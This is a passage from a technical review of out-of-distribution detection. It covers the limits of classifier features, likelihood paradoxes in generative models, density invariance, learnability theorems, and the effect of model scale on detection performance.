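| Full COSTARR score | 0.699 | 0.812 |

In the ResNet-50, the unweighted features are much more useful than the weighted ones. But the versions that use only one kind of feature also choose the class by similarity, so the very low figure of 0.365 may partly reflect poor classification. In Hiera-H, the weighted features do almost as well on their own, so the class weights can't have removed much useful information, and most of the improvement over MSP must come from comparing the image with its class average.

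### How irreducible is the error?

Some accurate classifiers already have the features that a detector needs. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) describes an electronic nose that identifies plant pathogens from the gases they give off. Its network classified the known classes almost perfectly. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) detected new classes poorly, but the Mahalanobis distance in a layer with only five units had an AUROC of 97.1%, the best of the methods tested. Both scores came from the same network, so MSP failed because of how it scored the inputs, not because the network lacked useful features.

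"Irreducible" is too strong a word for what Li and colleagues measured, even where the features seem inadequate. Their oracle is linear, so it can only divide feature space with a flat boundary. If ID features formed a cluster with OOD features in a ring around it, a linear oracle would do no better than chance, but distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. The oracle's shortfall is therefore only an estimate of the missing information, and a different detector could do better with the same features.

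The features can also change, and Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, measured how much this matters, using ResNet-34 networks and a non-linear oracle made of 1,000 decision trees. He treated six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as new, and split CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 new classes. He compared ordinary training with hybrid training, in which a second network is also trained to reconstruct the image from the features. He then retrained the networks with the new classes included, to see what the same architecture could learn from examples of them.

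| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hybrid | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 77.6 | 78.7 | 71.7 | 72.4 |
| Oracle, same features | 90.5 | 98.3 | 78.9 | 82.5 |
| Oracle, features retrained on new classes too | 98.7 | 99.7 | 80.9 | 84.5 |

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the oracle falls 9.5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Retraining on the new classes removes most of this gap, so the architecture could have learned the missing features, even though Li and colleagues' definition would count the whole gap as irreducible. Hybrid training removes nearly as much without training the network on any images of the new classes. Reconstructing an image requires details that classification can discard, and some of those details distinguish the new classes.

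Hybrid training made the features much more informative, but the maximum logit detector gained only about one point, because nothing identified which of the new information it should use. Li and colleagues found the same obstacle with irrelevant directions, and it looks harder to remove than the lack of suitable features.

On CIFAR-100, even the retrained networks fell well short of 100%. The architecture, the small images or the oracle itself could be the cause, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

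In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied why ordinary training discards useful features, and whether it has to. They looked at classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Everything the images have in common, such as the stain or the camera angle, is useless for telling the classes apart, just as straight edges were useless for telling cats from dogs. In six of their eight datasets, the network's 2,048 features varied in only about as many directions as there were classes.

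They prove that this limits detection by nearest-neighbour distance. The distance between the ID and OOD score distributions is at most

ε + 4τ²

where ε measures how differently ID and OOD images lie along the main directions, and τ² is the average squared length of the features outside those directions. If both are small, the two sets of scores nearly coincide. The proof assumes that OOD images, too, have little outside the main directions. In practice, OOD images had more there than ID images in 38 of 40 tests, so training had not erased the signal completely.

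To preserve more of it, Yang and colleagues added a second task to training. They took features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on varied images without labels, removed the directions that separate the classes, and trained the classifier to predict what remained. DINOv2 is not needed after training. For images from other domains, this lowered a ResNet-50's average FPR@95 by 12 to 13 points with both nearest-neighbour distance and the Mahalanobis score, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. A large part of the original error therefore came from the training objective, not from any limit on what an accurate classifier can represent.

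Replacing the classifier's features with those of its teacher, DINOv2, would not have been enough. Used alone, DINOv2 missed only 1.1% of images from other domains but 81.2% of images from new classes within the same domain. Its features separated satellite photographs from tissue slides well, but they were poor at separating an unknown type of tissue from the known ones.

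## Would perfect knowledge of the training data be enough?

A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its classes, whereas a generative model is trained to learn the distribution of the training inputs themselves. Many generative models can compute a probability density p(x) for any input x, which measures how concentrated the training distribution is around x. A simple detector could flag inputs with low density, on the expectation that a model of cats and dogs would give an airplane a low density and that a better model would make the detector more reliable. In practice, generative models often give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones, and some of the reasons would remain even if the density were exactly right.

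### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a model that turns images into random noise through reversible steps and can therefore compute each image's probability density. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

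| Training images | Bits per dimension, new ID images | Bits per dimension, OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension makes a typical house-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. The problem was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house-number images.

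This is less strange than it looks. Let p be the ID density and q the OOD density. Averaged over ID inputs, −log p(x) is the entropy H(p), which measures how varied those inputs are. Averaged over OOD inputs, it is

H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p describes the OOD inputs and is never negative. OOD inputs are more likely on average than ID inputs whenever this sum is smaller than H(p), which can happen if the OOD inputs are much less varied. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from a similar entropy analysis.

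A one-dimensional example shows how bad the result can be. Suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The OOD inputs cluster near the peak of the ID density, so ranking by the exact ID density gives an AUROC of (2/π) · arctan(0.1), or about 6%.

*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why the paradox is less common in tables of data than in images.

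### Density and typicality

One response is that a detector should look for typical inputs instead of dense regions. In high dimensions, samples can almost never fall near the point of highest density. For example, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, where the density is about e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at an ordinary sample. But nearly all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, units from the centre, because a thin shell at that distance has vastly more volume than the region inside it.

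Something similar happens with images. The FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but it never generated one. The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like a house number either.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed a test that flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. It accepts a batch of M inputs if

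| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H(p) | ≤ ε

They estimated the entropy H(p) from the training images and set the threshold ε using held-out in-distribution images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of in-distribution batches.

The test requires all the inputs in a batch to come from the same source. A system that encounters one strange object among many ordinary ones has no such batch to average. The test also fails if OOD inputs have ordinary likelihoods. With the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images overlapped so closely that no threshold could separate them.

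*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalised the typicality test and found that it worked well on the earlier benchmarks. It concluded that the failures of raw likelihood do not by themselves show that the models were inaccurate.

Li and colleagues object that whether a point is "typical" depends on which property one checks. In the 3,072-dimensional example, the centre has an atypical distance (0 instead of 55), but its coordinates average 0, which is typical. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical distance of √3,072, but its coordinates average 1, about 55 standard deviations above the expected value of 0. The two checks disagree about both points, so someone has to decide which property matters.

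### Changing the units

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more basic objection that applies even in one dimension and with an exact density. The numbers that represent an object are a matter of convention. A photograph can be stored as a grid of pixel values or as a losslessly compressed file, and it shows the same thing either way. They therefore propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same answer after any continuous, reversible change of representation.

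Density violates this principle. If y = f(x) is a reversible change of variable, then

p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Density is probability per unit of length, so stretching the scale around a point lowers the density there. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x).

Suppose a factory makes cubes whose side length x, in centimetres, lies between 1 and 2 with density 2x/3. An inspector could record each cube's side length or its volume, y = x³. Since dy/dx = 3x², the density of the volume is (2x/3) / (3x²) = 2 / (9x).

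| | Density by side | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm cube | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2 cm cube | 1.33 | 0.11 |

By side, the smaller cube looks more anomalous. By volume, the larger one does. The cubes are the same and both densities are exact.

One change of variable removes the ranking altogether. Let F be the cumulative distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability of a value no greater than x. Its derivative is the density itself, so after the change u = F(x) the new density is

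p_U(F(x)) = p_X(x) / p_X(x) = 1

Every input now has the same density, so a detector that ranks by density has an AUROC of 50%. The typicality test does no better, because H(p) is 0 for this uniform distribution and −log p(x) is 0 for every input, so the test accepts everything.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, for essentially any ranking of the inputs, some reversible change of variables produces a density with that ranking. In one dimension, a function whose derivative is p_X(x) / s(x) makes the new density equal a chosen positive score s(x). Fixing the overall shape of the distribution does not help, because in two or more dimensions a reversible change of variables can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while the distribution as a whole stays, for example, a standard Gaussian.

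The problem can also arise with ordinary pixels, without transformations designed to mislead a detector. Le Lan and Dinh describe an image of mostly nearly black pixels with a few white ones. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer, but their colours occupy about a thousandth of the volume in colour space, so the two groups have the same density. An exact density model accepts the white pixels, which a person would notice at once, and flags a particular shade of dark grey.

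A better objection is that digital images take a finite number of values, so each has a probability that relabelling cannot change. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not carry over directly to this case, but reply that the probabilities still depend on arbitrary choices about which inputs to treat as the same, such as how finely to round the colours.

### A worse model can be a better detector

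In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The exact ID density falls with distance from 0, so an ID input X outranks an OOD input Y if |X| < |Y|. This happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. The two are independent, and each follows N(2, 2), so each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). Therefore

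AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855

Treating smaller values of x as more familiar does better, with an AUROC of 0.921, the probability that X < Y. The exact density does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same score. An input at −2 is about 400 times more likely under the ID distribution than under the OOD one, while an input at 2 is about seven times more likely under the OOD one.

Now suppose the detector uses the density of a model N(μ, 1), which matches the true ID distribution only if μ = 0. The misfit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution, is μ²/2.

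| Centre of the model, μ | Misfit to the ID data | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 85.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 91.9 |
| Far below zero | Very large | 92.1 |

The models centred at 1 and −1 fit the ID data equally badly, but one is useless as a detector, while the other detects OOD data better than the exact model does. Li and colleagues point out that AUROC is highest when the model's error is infinite.

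The model centred at −1 does better only because its centre happens to be shifted away from the OOD inputs, so this result is no reason to prefer inaccurate models. If the OOD inputs followed N(−2, 1) instead, that model would drop to 50%, while the exact model would still reach 85.5%. If OOD inputs were equally likely to come from either side, ranking by the exact ID density would be the best possible rule.

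Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They used the model behind the Mahalanobis score, which fits a Gaussian to each class, on ResNet-50 features of ImageNet-1K. They then moved the shared covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As they did so, the fit to ID data steadily worsened and AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. All the models they compared were crude approximations of the feature distribution, so the experiment shows only that a better fit can hurt detection.

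They also trained RealNVP models, another reversible design, in several sizes on celebrity faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models with the worst fit were poor detectors, but as the fit improved, AUROC stopped rising and eventually fell. A Diffusion Transformer, a more modern image generator, detected iNaturalist photographs reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. When Li and colleagues added noise to texture images, the generator often restored them accurately, although it had been trained only on ImageNet-1K. It had evidently learned general rules about how pixels fit together that also apply to unfamiliar images.

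Capturing more detail can also make a model less useful for detecting anomalies. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures breed frequencies exactly will rate a typical dog as far more anomalous than a typical cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

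### Comparing two explanations

One remedy, suggested by the Gaussian example, is to rank inputs by the likelihood ratio p(x) / q(x), where q describes the alternative to the ID data. If q is the true OOD density, this is the rule that *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* identifies as best for rejecting OOD inputs. The average log ratio is then KL(p‖q) over ID inputs and −KL(q‖p) over OOD inputs, so it cannot be higher for OOD inputs. A change of variables divides both densities by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ratio.

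*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that ordinary likelihoods depend too heavily on background statistics. Its method divides the likelihood by that of a background model trained on perturbed versions of the training data. This considerably improved detection on images and genetic sequences. The method assumes the background model captures what familiar and unfamiliar inputs have in common, so that dividing by its likelihood leaves the meaningful part.

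According to Le Lan and Dinh, ranking by density alone also makes such an assumption, because it is equivalent to using a uniform q. But a distribution that is uniform over the sides of cubes is not uniform over their volumes, which is why the ranking changed with the units. A likelihood ratio makes the assumption explicit, but somebody still has to guess what the anomalies will be like.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other corrections that researchers have tried, including adjustments for image complexity, and criticizes them all for reducing the model to one or a few numbers.

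Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute detection failures to the models rather than to the use of density. If house numbers never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, their true density is zero. A change of variables cannot make a zero density positive, so an exact model would flag every house number. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight random noise to the images would make the density positive everywhere.

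For house numbers, the explanation that the models are inaccurate seems stronger. With slight noise, their true density would be positive but extremely small, far below the values Glow gave them. Le Lan and Dinh's argument matters more for anomalies that occur in the ID distribution, such as a rare disease in a collection of scans. These anomalies have positive density, and their density rank depends on the representation.

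### Three obstacles

Three obstacles can keep a detector from being perfect: ID and OOD inputs may overlap, the OOD distribution may be unknown, and the training data are limited. We can use the Gaussian example to quantify the effect of each.

| What the designer knows | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Both distributions exactly | 92.1 |
| The ID distribution exactly | 85.5 |
| Ten ID examples and the variance | 83.8 |

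Overlap between ID and OOD inputs causes a loss of 7.9 points that no detector could avoid. Ranking by ID density, because the OOD inputs are unknown, loses another 6.6. Estimating the ID mean from ten examples loses an average of 1.7 more, or only 0.2 with a hundred examples. Perfect knowledge of the training distribution would remove only the loss from estimating the mean.

The cost of overlap has a general limit. Total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At any threshold, let t be the share of ID inputs accepted and f the share of OOD inputs accepted. The accepted inputs form a set, so t − f cannot exceed TV. Since t cannot exceed 1 either,

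t ≤ min(1, f + TV)

AUROC is the area under the curve of t against f. Its largest possible value is therefore the area under a line that starts at height TV, rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1 at f = 1 − TV, and then stays flat:

AUROC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV · (1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.5, the limit is 87.5%, which some distributions reach. For example, if ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, half of each group lies in the shared region, where nothing distinguishes them. The best detector ranks inputs below 0.5 highest and those above 1 lowest, for an AUROC of 87.5%. In the Gaussian example, TV is 0.683 and the best achievable AUROC is 92.1%, below the limit of 95.0%.

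Overlap between ID and OOD images is unlikely to explain the poor results on standard benchmarks. The best rule for accepting or rejecting images has an AUROC of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups. If the 80% that MSP reaches on ImageNet-OOD were the best possible, TV could be at most 0.6, and any such rule's error rates on ID and OOD images would add up to at least 40%. The people who hand-picked those images can presumably tell them apart much better than that. The two groups can still overlap in a network's features, because the network can discard what distinguishes them.

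### Learning from familiar examples alone

The second obstacle is not knowing the OOD distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about the OOD inputs. Intuitively, whatever score a detector uses, the OOD inputs might score highest.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask which assumptions would be enough. Their learner receives a sample S of n labelled ID examples and no OOD ones. It chooses a hypothesis h from a fixed set H, such as all the functions that a particular neural network can represent. Each hypothesis assigns an input to one of K known classes or to an extra class for OOD. Its risk, or average loss, is

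R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in and R_out are the risks on ID and OOD inputs and α is the share of OOD inputs at test time. A learning algorithm A turns the sample into a hypothesis A(S). OOD detection is learnable for a collection of ID–OOD pairs if a single algorithm satisfies, for every pair in the collection,

E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here E is the average over training samples, and inf R(h) is the lowest risk that hypotheses in H can approach. Learnability therefore means getting close to the best available detector, which may still make errors. The definition for AUROC is similar, but replaces the excess risk with the shortfall from the best available AUROC.

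Since α is usually unknown, they require the algorithm to work for every value of it. They then prove that learnability requires the following condition for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

inf R(h) = (1 − α) · inf R_in(h) + α · inf R_out(h)

In words, H must contain hypotheses that come arbitrarily close to the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk at the same time. Overlap usually makes this impossible. In the earlier example with evenly spread inputs, suppose α = 0.5 and each error has a loss of 1. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero, but no single hypothesis can have a risk below 25%. The best way to treat the shared region depends on whether α is above or below one half, and ID examples give no information about that.

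Their main impossibility results cover two situations:

- **Any ID–OOD pair is possible.** OOD detection is not learnable if H contains at least two different ways of dividing inputs into ID and OOD.
- **ID and OOD inputs never overlap.** It is still not learnable if H has a finite VC dimension, every input is rejected by some hypothesis, and there is no limit on how many inputs a hypothesis can accept. In symbols, the last condition is sup |{x : h(x) ≤ K}| = ∞.

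The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability, so the second result shows how much the lack of OOD examples matters. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC.

Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, except for one secret number, and the OOD input is always that number. No input can be both ID and OOD, but a finite sample leaves almost every number unseen, and any of those could be the secret one. Even knowing the exact probability of every interval would not help identify it, because removing a single number changes none of those probabilities.

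The problem disappears if there are only 1,000 possible inputs, of which 999 are ID. With enough data, every ID input eventually turns up, and the missing one is OOD. This is one of the ways in which Fang and colleagues' impossibility results can fail to apply:

- **A finite number of possible inputs.** If ID and OOD inputs never overlap, a large enough fully connected network can learn to separate them. Digital images technically qualify, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so no one could collect them all.
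- **A finite number of possible ID distributions.** OOD detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, some hypothesis is nearly optimal both for the ID data and for every OOD distribution that might accompany it. This result also assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region.
- **Limits on density.** Learning is possible if an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between fixed positive limits, some hypothesis makes no errors, and H is not too complex. In the example of the secret number, all the OOD probability sits on one point, which breaks the density limit.
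- **A gap between ID and OOD inputs.** If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every ID input and all inputs lie in a bounded, closed region, nearest-neighbour detection works with enough data.

The last case is a formal version of far-OOD detection. Some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open when those tasks can be learned.

### How many examples are enough?

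Fang and colleagues use a strict definition, in which the same ε(n) must work for every ID–OOD pair in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability. They also consider a non-uniform version, in which the algorithm must still reach any desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution. They treat α as known, though this makes no difference in the cases below, where an error-free detector exists.

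| Assumptions about the inputs | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density varies smoothly | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No | No |
| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No |

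The two rows about convex regions apply in two or more dimensions. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The algorithm for the second row accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. Because of the gap, it never accepts an OOD input. It may reject ID inputs in areas the training examples don't cover, but these areas shrink as examples accumulate.

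The number of examples needed depends on how spread out the ID data are. Suppose they form equally common clusters, each narrower than τ and far from the others, so that one example is enough to cover a cluster. Covering 95% of the ID data on average then takes about 300 examples with 100 clusters and about 30,000 with 10,000 clusters. No single sample size is enough for every possible number of clusters, but the obstacle here is limited data, and the algorithm succeeds in both cases once it has enough examples.

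The result in the first row contradicts a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some hypothesis made no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove it with a class of hypotheses that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This class has a VC dimension of only 1. They also show that, if all one knows is that ID and OOD inputs never overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α). If half of the inputs are OOD, this bound is 25%, however many ID examples the algorithm sees.

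Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between ID and OOD inputs. Their positive results require the designer to know something about that property in advance, such as the size of τ. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distances, and a classifier's features may not preserve it.

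## Do larger models and more pretraining close the gap?

A network trained on millions of varied pictures almost has to learn to detect straight edges, which are of little use to a network trained only on cats and dogs. Larger networks with broader training should therefore have more of the features that a detector needs.

Most large networks now learn in two stages. During pretraining, they learn general features from a huge collection of images or text. Developers then either fine-tune all of the network's weights on the classes they care about, or freeze the network and train only a new last layer, called a linear probe. Newer models tend to be larger, more broadly pretrained and more accurate, so any of these changes could explain why they are better at detecting anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs.

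### A large gain on a hard pair

In an early and influential study, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as OOD. This is a near-OOD test because both datasets contain animals and vehicles. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger ImageNet database, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached an AUROC of 96%, up from a previous best of about 85%. The researchers also tried the task themselves and scored about 96%, although they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

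The table shows several of their networks. All but the last were pretrained on labelled ImageNet-21k images before fine-tuning. BiT is a family of ResNets, and MLP-Mixer is neither a ResNet nor a transformer.

| Network | ID accuracy (%) | AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) | AUROC, MSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, small | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT, large | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
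| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| ViT-B, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B, pretrained without labels | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

Some results support a link between accuracy and detection. Fine-tuning the transformer to the end raised its accuracy by 2.2 points and its AUROC with the Mahalanobis score by 2.5 points. The larger BiT model was also better than the smaller one at both classification and detection.

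Comparing other rows helps separate the possible causes. The large BiT has more than four times as many parameters as ViT-B and is slightly more accurate, yet its AUROC is 5.4 points lower. Neither size nor accuracy can explain that difference, nor can the pretraining images, which were the same for both networks. The two networks with about 89% accuracy have the same architecture but different pretraining, and their AUROCs differ by 4.3 points with the Mahalanobis score and 7.6 with MSP.

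Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in OOD detection, as is even more clearly seen when the datasets are swapped so that CIFAR-10 is ID. The small BiT and MLP-Mixer were 97.5% and 97.6% accurate, but MSP had an AUROC of 85.9% on BiT and 96.3% on MLP-Mixer.

Pretraining also helped on short DNA sequences, where the task was to flag bacteria discovered after the known classes. A pretrained transformer reached 89.8% accuracy and 77.5% AUROC, compared with 85.9% and 64.8% for a small convolutional network. The transformer's pretraining data included unlabelled sequences from the validation set. Some of these came from bacteria outside the known classes, but not from the new bacteria used in the final test.

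### Scale without a classifier

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence that scale helps. The paper tests 59 pairings of a frozen model with a detection task, 51 on images and eight on text. Its two detectors use only unlabelled ID examples and need no classifier, so ID accuracy has no direct effect on the results.

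One detector simplifies the Mahalanobis score by fitting a single Gaussian to the features of all ID examples, instead of giving each class its own centre.

The other, ReSCOPED, is a kind of typicality test. It trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features, which takes about two minutes, and uses it to estimate s(z), the direction and steepness of the rise in log density at a feature vector z. It then computes

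T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −trace(∇s(z))

The denominator measures how sharply the log density curves. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) is −z and κ(z) is d, so T(z) = ‖z‖² / d. Typical samples lie about √d from the centre, so their T is close to 1, while the centre has a T of 0. Real features don't follow a standard normal distribution, so ReSCOPED learns which values of T are usual for ID examples and flags unusual ones.

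On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% with DINOv3-L, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. This is close to the 96% that Fort and colleagues got by fine-tuning with labels. A frozen model can therefore be a good near-OOD detector without training on the in-distribution classes.

DINOv3 comes in several sizes pretrained on the same images, so comparing them shows the effect of size separately from the breadth of pretraining. Besides the small CIFAR images, Barkley and colleagues used two harder tests, SSB-hard and NINCO, with ImageNet-200 as ID. SSB-hard comes from Vaze and colleagues' Hard classes, and NINCO is the hand-checked set on which Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR.

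| AUROC (%) | DINOv3-S | DINOv3-B | DINOv3-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs house numbers, Mahalanobis | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | 61.7 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO, Mahalanobis | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO, ReSCOPED | 61.2 | 83.8 | 91.0 |

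Larger models did much better on all the near-OOD tests, and the choice of detector mattered less for them. Averaged over the two ImageNet-200 tests, the difference between the detectors shrank from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 3.7 in the middle one and 0.5 in the largest. The exception was house numbers, which the smallest model detected best, although all three models did very well.

The gains across generations of DINO were less even. Barkley and colleagues compared the ViT-B models from versions 1, 2 and 3. With the Mahalanobis score, average AUROC over nine small-image tests rose from 96.1% to 97.5% and then 99.0%. But most of those tests were already close to 100% with version 1, and almost nine-tenths of the total rise came from CIFAR-10 against house numbers. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 89.5% to 95.2% and then fell to 92.3%. ReSCOPED improved with each version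 on that pair, so the fall depends on the detector.

Results on text were similar. Barkley and colleagues tested Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on two tasks. On the task of rejecting requests that a virtual assistant doesn't support, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose with model size, from 85.6% to 86.7% to 90.3%, compared with 79.1% for BERT, a much smaller and older model. On the task of separating film reviews from other kinds of text, the largest Qwen3 reached 95.1%, below BERT's 96.5%.

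### What the largest models still miss

Li and colleagues compared twelve image models and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The models ranged in size from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which has over a billion parameters and was trained on internet-scale data. For each model, they measured the AUROC of an oracle (a linear classifier trained with OOD examples) and the best AUROC among six ordinary detectors.

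Even with the largest model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, and this shortfall shrank very slowly as models grew. The best ordinary detector always scored below the oracle, and irrelevant directions in feature space again caused much of the difference. Larger models therefore had more of the information needed for detection, but the detectors still could not isolate it.

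With the maximum logit as the score, a ResNet-50 accepted 80.4% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD as familiar (FPR@95). ViT-G/14, which has roughly 40 times as many parameters and far broader pretraining, still accepted 44.8%.

These results don't contradict the headline AUROC of 94.3%, although they look very different, because that figure comes from small CIFAR images. On the ImageNet-200 tests, Barkley and colleagues' own figures for DINOv3-L are 9 to 15 points short of perfect, a larger shortfall than the oracle's 5 points with ViT-G/14. ImageNet-1K may be harder still, because a new object is more likely to resemble one of a thousand ID classes than one of 200.

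The claim that detector choice stops mattering needs more caution. Two detectors can agree because both use all the relevant information in the features, or because both miss the same things. Barkley and colleagues compared only two detectors and did not include an oracle. Li and colleagues' results suggest that both detectors could still improve a lot with information about which features to use.

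Scale also appears to help faster in Barkley and colleagues' study than in Li and colleagues'. From DINOv3-S to DINOv3-L, the Mahalanobis score's shortfall on NINCO fell from 30 points to 9. But Barkley and colleagues measured a real detector, which started with more avoidable error than an oracle would. Their three models were also pretrained on the same images, whereas Li and colleagues' twelve differed in training method and data as well as size.

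A rough extrapolation suggests that the model size needed to close the gap depends heavily on the test set. The three DINOv3 models have about 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. If the shortfall keeps falling by the same proportion with each doubling of size, reaching an AUROC of 99% would take a model about 150 times as large as DINOv3-L for NINCO and about 10,000 times as large for SSB-hard. Three models are too few for a real forecast, and the trend could speed up or stop. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) found that, on another hard set, even the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 accepted 64.4% of OOD images with its best detector.

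### New to the label set, but not to the network

Broad pretraining makes it harder to say what "unfamiliar" means for a model. Suppose a developer pretrains a network on labelled pictures of cats, dogs, airplanes and thousands of other things, then fine-tunes it on only cats and dogs. The new classifier has no output for airplanes, but it may still have features that respond to wings and engines. Airplane pictures are OOD for this classifier even though the network was pretrained on them.

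The vision transformer that did not fit Vaze and colleagues' trend was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the "unseen" classes, as was their MLP-Mixer. Fort and colleagues' test has the same complication, because ImageNet-21K also contains cars, ships, cats and most of the other things shown in CIFAR-10.

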